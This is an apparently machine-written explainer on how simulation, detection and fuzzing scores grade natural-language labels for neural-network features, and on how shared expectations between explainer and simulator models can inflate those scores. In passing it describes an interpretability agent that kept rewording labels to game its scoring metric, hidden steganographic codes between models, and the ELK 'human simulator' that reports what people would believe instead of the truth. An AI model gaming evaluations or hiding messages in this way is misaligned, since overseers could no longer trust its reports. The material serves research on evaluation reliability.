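# Shared expectations between explainer and simulator models in the scoring of feature labels

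## How does simulation scoring grade a feature label?

Simulation scoring tests a written description of one small part of a neural network. One language model, the explainer, reads texts that the part responds to strongly and writes a short description of what the part responds to. A second language model, the simulator, reads the description and predicts how strongly the part will respond to each word of other texts. The score is the correlation between those predictions and the real responses. The OpenAI paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and researchers still use it, along with several later tests that are based on it and need less computation.

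A high score should mean that the description is true of the part, but it can also result from expectations that the explainer and simulator share. Both learned from human writing, and in many studies they are the same model. Suppose a part responds strongly to a few texts about court cases. The explainer writes "legal terms", and the simulator predicts high values on words like "judge" and "appeal". The score may be high even if the part responds to something else in court reports. A shared prior is an expectation that both models have before seeing any evidence about the part. How much it can affect the score depends on how the test works.

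### Features and their labels

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. To do this, its layers compute many intermediate numbers. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers, called its activation, at each token. The model under study is called the subject model. Bills and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons.

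To find out what a neuron does, a person can look at the texts that activate it most and try to say what they have in common. When OpenAI announced the work in May 2023, it pointed out that this inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. A second difficulty, which automation does not remove, is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in an image model that responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share neurons.

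Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to pull the concepts apart again. An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the subject model's internal activity. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, write it as

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x)-b_d)+b_e\big)_i,\qquad \hat\phi(x)=b_d+\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers that one layer of the subject model produces at a token. The first equation turns it into a much longer list of $m$ values, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The second equation rebuilds the original list by adding up directions $d_i$, each multiplied by $f_i(x)$. Training favours an accurate reconstruction from few non-zero values. Each $f_i$ is a feature and, like a neuron, has an activation at every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and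 colleagues, 2024) studied SAEs with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time. Scoring treats neurons and SAE features alike, and "feature" can mean either.

A label is a short description of a feature. One example from Paulo and colleagues is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". Many papers call labels explanations or interpretations.

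### The procedure of 2023

Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with its highest activations. The explainer was GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. It received these excerpts with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a label.

GPT-4 was also the simulator, working from a fresh prompt. The prompt contains a short instruction, some worked examples for other neurons, the label, and a new text in which each token has the word "unknown" in place of its true activation. At each "unknown", the model assigns probabilities to the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation is their probability-weighted average. If GPT-4 assigns 10 percent to 0, 70 percent to 1 and 20 percent to 2, the prediction is 1.1. The instruction also includes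 a note that most activations will be zero, which gives the simulator some information about the answer before the label appears.

The last step compares the predictions with the truth. Write $a_t$ for the feature's true activation at token $t$, $\hat a_t$ for the simulator's prediction, and a bar for an average over all tokens. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}} .$$

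The correlation is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true activations, around 0 when the two are unrelated, and negative when they move in opposite directions. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) explains that OpenAI's released code pools the tokens from all the test texts and computes a single correlation over them. This differs in an important way from computing a correlation for each text and averaging the results.

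To show what earns a label a high score under the formula, this example compares two labels for a feature that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, discussed in July 2024. The feature is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The example text is "Don't stop near that stop", with each word counted as one token and invented activations.

| | Don't | stop | near | that | stop |
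|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from "the word *stop*" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Prediction from "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first label, the averages are 1.6 and 3.6. The products of the deviations sum to 43.2, and the square roots in the denominator are about 7.16 and 9.86, so $r = 43.2/70.5 \approx 0.61$. The second label scores exactly 1 even though its prediction of 9 is too high, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions.

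The broad label loses points here only because the text contains a second, ordinary "stop". If the last word were "house", both labels would score 1. EleutherAI concluded more generally that simulation scoring favours recall, meaning that a label covering every case where the feature is active can score well even if it also covers many cases where the feature is inactive. Whether an over-broad label loses points therefore depends on which texts the tester includes.

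### Random texts and top texts

A random sample is the most natural choice of test texts, since a label should hold for text in general, but most features are rarely active and may not activate anywhere in a small sample. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01 percent of tokens. If activations were independent, ten random excerpts of 64 tokens each, or 640 tokens in total, would have about a 6 percent chance of containing at least one activation. In the other 94 percent of cases, every true activation is zero, so the formula divides by zero and gives no score.

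Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix texts that activate the feature strongly with texts drawn at random. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the protocol to SAE features. They measured each feature on 50,000 text fragments and took the 20 with the highest activations. GPT-4 wrote the label from five of these, and GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five more of them and five random fragments. Cunningham and colleagues said that random fragments would be preferable if one could use enough of them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a teaching summary of this literature, give another reason for the mix. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple true label, but its top texts tend to show only one of its roles, so the mix tests the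 method as if polysemanticity had already been solved.

Paulo and colleagues accept the mix as a cheap way to reduce noise but note that it introduces bias. Chen works out what kind. Any pooled correlation splits into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}\;r_{\text{within}}\;+\;\sqrt{B\hat B}\;r_{\text{between}} .$$

The first part is credit for picking out the right tokens within a text, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation that remains after subtracting each text's average. The second is credit for knowing which texts have high activations overall, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the averages. $B$ is the share of the variation in the true activations that lies between texts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. Much of the variation in the true activations lies between texts when half the test texts come from the very top of a feature's range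 and the other half are random.

On 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, GPT-4's simulations have an average correlation of 0.160. Chen compared this with a predictor that gives every token in a text the same value, the text's true average activation, and found that it reaches 0.288. No simulator could use this predictor in practice, since it needs the true averages. But a cruder rule, which predicts 1 throughout the five top texts and 0 everywhere else, averages 0.227 and beats GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen does not consider it a defect that scoring gives credit for distinguishing between texts, because a label that correctly names the subject of the top texts deserves some credit. However, this means that part of a label's score can come from conveying the general topic of those texts, and two models trained on similar writing are especially likely to agree about topic.

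### Ablation scoring

Correlation compares two lists of numbers and takes no account of what the feature does in the subject model. Bills and colleagues had a stricter test for that, ablation scoring. The tester runs the subject model on a text, overwrites the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions, and looks at how far the model's next-token probabilities shift. As a yardstick, the tester also overwrites the neuron with its constant average activation $\mu$. In Atkinson and Feucht's notation,

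$$\text{ablation score}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n{=}s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n{=}\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]} ,$$

where $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $n$ is the neuron, $s(x)$ is the list of simulated activations, and AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, averaged over the tokens. If the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, the score is 1. If they disturb it as much as the constant does, the score is 0.

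Ablation scoring, unlike correlation scoring, is sensitive to the scale of the predictions, so predicting 9 instead of 8 has too strong an effect on the model. Oikarinen and Weng, who use both kinds of score for image models, add two scaling parameters to correct for this. The greater obstacle is the amount of compute that ablation needs. Bills and colleagues treated ablation as the gold standard but mostly reported correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. OpenAI listed the omission of neurons' effects as a limitation of the work. For instance, a neuron that is active on full stops might be preparing the model to capitalise the next word or might be counting sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both.

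### The person behind the simulator

The simulator stands in for a human reader. Oikarinen and Weng say explicitly that a good label should let a simulator, or a person, predict the activations accurately. OpenAI's longer-term aim was to help people find safety problems inside models, and a label that only GPT-4 could use would be of little help with that. Atkinson and Feucht describe this worry as one about steganography, or hidden messages, because a label might carry information that improves the simulator's predictions in a way no human reader could follow. Bills and colleagues looked into this by asking people to judge labels, and people preferred the ones that scored well.

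This is decent evidence against hidden messages but weaker evidence that the labels are true. People may find a label convincing because it sounds like something a neuron would respond to, and they get that sense from much the same writing as GPT-4 does. Asking human readers to make the simulator's predictions would be closer to what the score is meant to measure. According to Atkinson and Feucht, larger simulators performed better but had not reached human performance.

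GPT-4 wrote and scored a label for each of the 307,200 neurons, and OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting". Larger explainers wrote somewhat better labels, though GPT-4's labels were still worse than human-written ones. Asking GPT-4 for counterexamples and then revising the label also raised scores. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower for larger subject models.

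Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in the model's activity that could be explained better than individual neurons. They started from random directions, wrote and simulated a label for each, adjusted the direction so that its activations matched the simulator's predictions more closely, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718 on top-and-random texts, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. The gain is large, but the search optimised for agreement with the simulator, so it favoured directions that GPT-4 could describe and then recognise, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most in the subject model.

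### Detection and fuzzing

By 2024 SAEs had produced millions of features, and simulation took too much compute to run on all of them because it requires a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues, continuing the work that EleutherAI had described that July, proposed tests with yes-or-no answers. They argued that an SAE feature is inactive almost everywhere, so most of its variation is in whether it is active at all. A good label should therefore work as a classifier that separates texts where the feature is active from texts where it is not.

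In detection, the scoring model receives the label and a few short texts and predicts which texts activate the feature. Given the tight-end label, it should pick a sentence about the footballer Rob Gronkowski but not one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. It does not have to identify the word responsible.

Unlike detection, fuzzing tests individual words. Some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer says whether the marks are in the right place. For example, marks around "tight end" are correct, but marks around "about" in a sentence on offensive line coaches are not. Fuzzing is closer to simulation than detection is. Paulo and colleagues recommend running both tests because a label that names the right words but leaves out the required context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. The usual measure for either test is balanced accuracy, which averages the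 share of correct answers on active texts and the share on inactive ones, so a scorer that always says yes gets 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with Llama 70B, an open model, would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for simulation. The simulation estimate is for the quick form, which covers a whole text in one pass and needs probabilities that the providers of leading closed models do not release. Predicting one token at a time does not require those probabilities, but would cost $18,700.

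Fuzzing and detection, which take less compute than simulation, seem to match human judgment about as well. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against about 700 texts on a four-point scale, from unrelated to the text up to an accurate description of the active tokens. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. The raters compared each label with particular texts, which is a firmer check than asking which label people prefer. With only 81 labels, though, the gaps between the three methods are too small to support strong conclusions.

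### Scoring methods in 2026

Simulation scoring is still used in its original form. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that uses several cooperating models to label polysemantic neurons, grades its labels by the Pearson correlation between simulated and true activations on texts not used for labelling. *LINE* (2026) does the same for image models, using SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, as the simulator and a standard collection of photographs as the test set.

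For SAE features, the yes-or-no tests have largely replaced simulation. Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features and their labels, stores fuzzing scores, and SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs, uses detection. Both methods are part of delphi, EleutherAI's open-source software. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) calls scores of this kind the main instrument for assessing how interpretable SAE features are, even though in its own experiments a feature's score could change a great deal with the choice of test texts. Alongside simulation, detection and fuzzing, the paper includes a fourth measure, purity. A model rates how well ordinary texts fit the label, and the score depends on whether the feature's highest activations fall on the texts that fit.

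In all of these methods, the same model can write a label and read it, and often does. In van der Ben and colleagues' main set-up, Google's Gemini Flash both writes the labels and scores them. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to language models that generate text by diffusion, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write each label and then predict from it which texts will activate the feature.

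## How could expectations shared by the two models raise a label's score?

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, which adapts simulation scoring to image models, Oikarinen and Weng say that the simulator should be a different model from the explainer. Otherwise, the explainer could describe a neuron in "an uninterpretable code", or with a concept it has misunderstood, and still get a high score because the simulator shares the code or the misunderstanding. They also say that the simulator must be able to predict a response to any image from any concept a label might name, and that it should be "human aligned", so that its predictions resemble those a person would make.

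Oikarinen and Weng set up their own simulator, SigLIP, with human alignment in mind. It estimates the probability that the named concept is present in an image, whereas GPT-4 predicted activation values directly in the 2023 procedure. They consider this closer to how people think about concepts, and they tuned the probabilities to match human-made image labels.

Their best explainer, like the simulator, used a SigLIP model, though a different one. They repeated the scoring with a simulator from the older CLIP family. For neurons in the image network ResNet-50, the average score of the labels chosen with SigLIP fell from 0.377 to 0.296. Labels built from human annotations, without SigLIP, fell less, from 0.292 to 0.255. CLIP is probably a weaker simulator, which would explain why scores fell for every method. The larger drop for SigLIP's labels suggests that using a related simulator had also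 raised their scores, though they still ranked first with CLIP.

The two requirements work together against codes and misunderstandings that only models have, and a person in the simulator's place would meet both. They conflict when people share the explainer's expectation. Suppose that people and language models both expect a feature to respond to what a text is about and not to its punctuation. A simulator that predicts as people do will have this expectation, whoever trained it, and one without it would be less human aligned. Switching to a different human-aligned model can therefore remove errors peculiar to the explainer, but not the shared expectation. How many errors it removes depends on how similar separately trained models are, which researchers have measured.

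Dropping human alignment would be a poor remedy, because the labels are meant for people. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) sets a rule for people predicting a model's answers from its explanations. They should follow the explanation where it applies and otherwise use human knowledge, since checking the model's own assumptions in every case would take too long. For example, a model might explain that "Omnivores can use chopsticks" and then answer that pigs cannot, because it wrongly classes pigs as non-omnivores. Its answer is consistent with its explanation, but a person who knows that pigs are omnivores would predict the opposite. The same rule suits feature labels, which are only a few words long and leave much for the reader to fill in, and it brings human assumptions into the predictions by design.

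### Codes, misreadings and familiar concepts

Write $a(x)$ for the feature's true activation on a text $x$, and $s(x,e)$ for the simulator's prediction when it has read the label $e$. The score is

$$\text{score}(e)=\mathrm{corr}\big(a(x),\,s(x,e)\big),$$

computed over the test texts. A person with the same label would make somewhat different predictions, $h(x,e)$. Anyone who wants to use the label needs $\mathrm{corr}(a(x),h(x,e))$ to be high, and on text in general. The score can overstate this in two ways. The simulator may get more out of the label than a person would, or the test texts may happen to suit the label. Private codes and shared misreadings do the first, and familiar concepts do the second.

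A private code would be the kind of hidden message that Atkinson and Feucht worried about. The same worry came up in the Alignment Research Center's contest for methods of getting a model to report what it knows. Many entrants proposed rewarding the reporting model when a second model could use its answers. In *ELK prize results*, the organisers objected that the two models could then communicate by steganography. The reporting model could vary the phrasing of an answer without changing its meaning, or answer arbitrarily where no human knows the truth, and the second model could decode the pattern. Entrants tried to prevent this by stripping out the wording and checking answers for consistency. The organisers replied that any detail the evidence doesn't settle, such as events on the dark side of the moon, could still carry a message.

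The wording of a feature label could also carry a meaning that only the models share. "Legal terms", "words about law" and "law-related vocabulary" mean much the same to a person, but two models could share a different prediction for each. A human reader learns nothing from a coded label that looks like gibberish, but may be badly misled by one that looks like an ordinary phrase, because they take it at face value and see no sign that anything is wrong.

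Two models need some way to arrive at a code, however. In the contest proposals, they would learn it through training. In ordinary simulation scoring, nobody trains the explainer on the score, so a code seems unlikely. Repeatedly revising labels to raise the score is closer to training. *Automating interpretability with agents*, by Parkhamchuk and Payne, describes an agent that uses tools to investigate SAE features and revises its labels as it goes. On one feature, the agent rephrased its label 45 times in a row in pursuit of a 2 percent gain, without investigating any further. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the scoring method. They did not find a hidden code, but a search that keeps whichever wording scores best could arrive at one without anyone intending it.

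Shared misreadings can arise without any search, because two models may already interpret a word in the same unusual way. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports an example. The researchers added a new word to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-3-4B and trained only the numbers that represent it, until asking for an answer of that kind produced a single sentence. They then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The instruction had an even larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4.

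Suppose an explainer gives the label "lack" to a feature that responds to terse writing. A simulator with Gemma's understanding of the word would predict high activations on terse texts and score well. The label would mislead a person, who would look for texts about absence or shortage. Changing the simulator from Gemma to Gemini would not reveal the problem, though a model from another company might. Such cases may be uncommon. Most of the synonyms Gemma offered for a word meaning long replies, such as "detailed" and "lengthy", are ones a person would choose too. Across seven simple concepts, the best single-word synonym produced on average only 39 percent of the intended change in Gemma's replies, compared with 92 percent for the trained word.

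Ordinary ambiguity can have the same effect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) notes that English speakers differ on whether the label "years between 2000 and 2003" includes the end years. If a feature is active on all four years and both models include the end years, the label can score perfectly, but a reader who excludes them will wrongly expect the feature to be inactive on 2000 and 2003.

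If the two models share a code or a misreading, the simulator can predict the feature from the label, on new texts as well as old ones. A person may not be able to do the same, and a test with human readers would show this.

A false label that names a familiar concept is harder to catch because it misleads human readers in the same way as the simulator. For example, the label "legal terms" would be false if the feature actually followed some other rule in court reports. The simulator and a person would both understand the label as intended, but it would mislead them on every text where the concept and the rule differ. Human readers who made predictions for the same test texts would therefore give the label much the same score.

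### When a wrong label scores well

The explainer and simulator cannot reach a high score just by agreeing with each other. The formula compares the simulator's predictions with activations that the subject model produced, and neither of the other two models can change those. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the explainer's concept applies to a text and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also that the simulator's errors in applying the concept have nothing to do with the feature. Then

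$$\mathrm{corr}(a,s)=\mathrm{corr}(a,c)\times\mathrm{corr}(c,s).$$

The second factor measures how well the simulator shares the explainer's concept. It is at most 1, so even perfect agreement only raises the score to the correlation between the concept and the feature on the test texts. If that correlation is 0.7, the label scores 0.7 when the simulator shares the concept completely, and 0.35 when the simulator's predictions correlate 0.5 with the concept. If the concept and the feature are uncorrelated on the test texts, the score is zero however closely the two models agree.

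A wrong label can therefore score well only on test texts where the expected concept and the feature's real rule coincide. Imagine a feature that fires after an opening quotation mark. The explainer is given passages of conversation between characters and labels the feature "dialogue". The feature fires in 10 of the 20 test texts. Of those 10, 8 are dialogue, and the other 2 quote a song title and a court ruling. Of the 10 texts where it doesn't fire, 1 is dialogue, set out like a play script without quotation marks. The simulator predicts 1 for every dialogue text and 0 for the rest.

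| | Dialogue (prediction 1) | Not dialogue (prediction 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Feature silent | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

When both quantities are either 0 or 1, the Pearson correlation can be worked out from these counts. Multiply the two cells where the prediction is right, subtract the product of the two cells where it is wrong, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

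$$r=\frac{8\times 9-2\times 1}{\sqrt{10\times 10\times 9\times 11}}=\frac{70}{\sqrt{9900}}\approx 0.70 .$$

That would be an excellent result by the standards of the 2023 study, yet the label is wrong. It seems roughly right because most opening quotation marks in this sample introduce speech, which may not hold in other texts. Suppose the tester keeps the same feature, label and models, but replaces some of the firing texts with newspaper and academic prose, where quotation marks have other uses, and some of the silent texts with novels that mark speech with dashes. If 5 of the 10 firing texts and 5 of the 10 silent texts are then dialogue, the score is 0. If 2 of the firing texts and 5 of the silent texts are dialogue, the score is about −0.31.

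Contrast contexts are designed to use this effect. The benchmark *ALMANACS* (2023) takes a related approach to explanations of whole models' behaviour. It measures how well explanations help a language model predict another model's behaviour, and its test scenarios differ systematically from its training scenarios to encourage faithful explanations.

"Dialogue" is a reasonable guess given the explainer's evidence. If 80 percent of the texts on which the feature fires are dialogue, five excerpts drawn independently from them are all dialogue with probability $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. So about a third of the time, the explainer sees no firing text that counts against "dialogue". "Text after an opening quotation mark" fits the same excerpts, so the explainer's choice between the two labels depends heavily on which one it expects beforehand.

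Excerpts from the top of a feature's range may be even less informative than randomly chosen ones. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much each image contributes to a neuron's total effect on ResNet-50's output. Out of 50,000 images, the 100 with the highest activations accounted for about 1.5 percent of the effect on average, and images with lower activations often looked quite different. A label based on the top images can therefore miss most of what a neuron does, and test images from the same narrow range are unlikely to reveal the omission.

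The product formula relies on the simulator's errors being unrelated to the feature, which may not be true. A simulator might predict higher values near quotation marks whatever the label, because they stand out. If the feature is also more active there, the label's score rises without the label having helped the prediction. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) raised the same objection to simulation tests in general, arguing that a simulator's success does not show that the explanation is good if the simulator can guess the answer from the input alone. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that simulators can agree closely with a model without any explanation. Shuffled-label controls test for the same effect in feature scoring.

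### Features that no familiar phrase fits

Reliance on familiar phrases can also make a score too low. A feature that follows a precise rule may still score badly if no short phrase leads the simulator to the right predictions. When OpenAI announced the work of Bills and colleagues, it acknowledged that some neurons might represent concepts that people do not understand or have no words for. Such a concept might resemble one studied by Hewitt and colleagues, who trained a new word to stand for replies to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. That property has no everyday name.

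You can't tell from a low score which kind of failure has occurred. Oikarinen and Weng list three possible causes of their own low scores: the neurons have no simple explanation, the labels are poor, or the simulator is not good enough. They attribute a large part of the problem to the neurons, but they also describe a case where the simulator may be at fault. Some of their annotation-based labels used the word "leporid", the group of animals that includes rabbits. Such a label can be correct and still score badly if the simulator can't interpret the word.

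Coining a new term for an unfamiliar concept would probably make the problem worse. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which replacing one word of a sentence with a recent near-synonym nearly halved the quality of machine translation on average. A simulator has little basis for predicting anything from a term that was not in its training data, unless someone trains it on the new word, as Hewitt and colleagues did.

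Even when suitable words exist, a more careful label can score lower than a simpler one. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared automated labels with human experts' labels for 27 SAE features of Gemma-2-2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated labels and scored all the labels. The experts had tested prompts on the subject model and changed the features' activations to see the effects. Their labels averaged 58.0 percent on detection, compared with 85.1 percent for the standard labels from EleutherAI's delphi software. For one feature, delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent. The experts wrote that the feature activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and their label scored 59 percent.

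The expert label includes "so far", so a competent reader should pick out the same texts with it. The drop therefore probably comes from how Haiku applied the label. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the extra qualifications confuse the scorer. They also found that activations below the top of a feature's range, which are the great majority, are much noisier, so a label that tries to cover them tends to need qualifications. The result could mean that Haiku's labels suit Haiku's expectations or, more simply, that any model finds short labels easier to apply. With only one scoring model, the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Parkhamchuk and Payne take the low human scores as weak evidence that the SAE features, and not the labelling methods, limit the scores.

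Some features are easier to understand by what they cause the model to write next than by the input text. Parkhamchuk and Payne put about 15 percent of the features they examined in this group. A human labeled one of them as anticipating a next token related to applications. That label scored 55 percent on detection, while delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5 percent. Detection doesn't measure whether a label correctly describes the feature's effect. Paulo and colleagues tried to fill this gap with intervention scoring, which tests a label against what happens when the tester alters the feature, and found that it explains some features that other methods miss.

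### The human simulator of 2021

The concern that a model might describe what people would expect, regardless of what is actually happening, predates simulation scoring. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its best-known form and introduced the term "human simulator", which refers to a way of answering questions, not to the simulator that scores labels.

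Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, uses camera footage and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted footage and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. Some plans might tamper with the camera, so that the footage shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in its internal calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a reporter, a component that reads these calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. Its training data come from simple situations where people are sure of the answer.

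Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and reports that. People are right in the training situations, so the two answers are always the same there. Once the AI finds a form of tampering that people can't detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

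The direct translator fits the training data no better than the human simulator, and it fits worse wherever the data contain human mistakes, because the human simulator reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would favour the direct translator. One candidate was a penalty on complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. But the size of that model is fixed, while translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows, so the human simulator could be the simpler of the two when the predictor is large enough.

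The label "dialogue" resembles the human simulator's answer. It is the description that a person would give, it fits the available examples, and only cases where it differs from the truth can show that it is wrong. Another example from the 2021 report shows when a rough human description is acceptable. In it, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while an AI knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues would let the AI say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people call miasma. If a poisoner made the guests ill, that answer would be wrong, even though people might still infer miasma. By this standard, "dialogue" would be acceptable as a loose name for whatever activates the feature if it picked out the right texts, but it fails to do so when quotation marks appear without speech or speech appears without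 quotation marks.

Eliciting latent knowledge is hard because nobody can supply correct answers for the cases that matter most. Feature labels are easier to check, because a tester can run the subject model on any text and read off the feature's activation. Once someone thinks of quotation marks as a rival explanation to "dialogue", the tester can decide between the two with a few well-chosen texts. The difficulty is in thinking of the rival, and a tester with the same expectations as the two models may not think of it.

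The two errors also arise differently. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the model has the correct information, for instance when it uses the diamond's absence to predict the footage but still reports that the diamond is there. An explainer that wrongly writes "dialogue" normally doesn't have the correct answer. It is usually a separate model that has guessed from a handful of excerpts with activations attached. Unlike the reporter, which is trained on human answers about the vault, the explainer hasn't been trained on human answers about features. Its preference for "dialogue" comes from its general training on text.

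Finally, Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer, such as whether a diamond is in a room. A feature's rule, however, may have no counterpart in human language, in which case there is no direct translation for the explainer to find.

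## Does the simulator use the label or what it already expects?

A simulator may predict well without using the explanation in its prompt. To test for this, researchers remove the explanation or replace it with a wrong one and measure how much of the score remains. Two studies from autumn 2026 did this and got results that seem to conflict. In one, language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers almost as well without explanations as with them. In the other, the simulation scores of features fell nearly to zero when the simulator received another feature's label. The results differ because a simulator can guess much more about a classifier than about a feature without an explanation.

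### Predicting a classifier from its class names

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of text classifiers, which assign each text to one of a few classes. One classifier names a person's profession from a short biography, and another judges whether a film review is positive. The explanations list concepts found inside the classifier, describe each in a few words, and state how strongly each counts for or against a class. The simulator's prompt describes the task and, in some versions, adds sample texts with the classifier's answers and an explanation of the classifier. The simulator then predicts the classifier's answers on new texts, and the score is the share it gets right.

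These scores concern classifiers' final outputs, not feature activations. Some of the concepts came from SAEs, but nobody compared the descriptions of these concepts with their activations.

With GPT-4o mini as the simulator and the real class names in the prompt, explanations made no detectable difference. Poché and colleagues suspected that the model was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. Poché and a partly new team investigated this further in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used six collections of texts (biographies, news, two sets of film reviews and two sets sorted by emotion) and four simulators (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B). They added two more kinds of explanation: lists of the words that mattered most to a decision, and short written rationales. Scores passed 0.7 on several datasets even when the prompt gave only the task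 and the class names, with no explanation and no example of the classifier's behaviour.

That is a high score because the team had chosen the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that always names the correct class agrees with the classifier on the half it got right and disagrees on the other half, for a score of 0.5. If $p$ is the share of the classifier's correct answers that the simulator matches, and $q$ is the share of its mistakes, then

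$$\text{score}=\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,q .$$

Even with $p=1$, a score of 0.7 requires $q=0.4$, so the simulator must have reproduced at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes without being shown any of its answers.

Two separately trained models can make the same mistakes if the same texts mislead both. For instance, both might classify a psychologist who teaches at a university as a professor. Some reference answers may also be wrong or debatable, so when both models give the more sensible answer, the scoring counts it as a shared mistake. In either case, the simulator's score came from what it already had in common with the classifier.

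Explanations helped little. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi, average scores were around 0.64 to 0.68 with or without them. Concepts generally raised the score by one to three points, word lists gave a statistically reliable gain only for Qwen, and rationales gave none. Llama did worse on average with every kind of explanation, perhaps partly because it was the weakest of the four models.

The content of the explanations hardly mattered either. When the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method's leading concept for dentists was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", marked as counting against the class, and another's was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", marked as counting for it. The second concept is far more informative about dentists, yet both methods averaged 0.712.

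Simulators most clearly judged the text themselves, instead of predicting the classifier's output, on film reviews from IMDB. Given only the class names, every simulator matched the correct sentiment more than 90 percent of the time, but whatever the prompt contained, they matched the classifier's answers only 45 to 53 percent of the time. Explicitly telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even where the simulator would disagree, generally lowered scores across the datasets. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator's own judgment was a poorer guide.

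These gains may be small because the simulators ignored useful explanations, or because the explanations contained little that the simulators didn't already know. The team favours the first possibility but doesn't consider it proved, and notes that simulators larger than 15 billion parameters, or ones that reason before answering, might behave differently.

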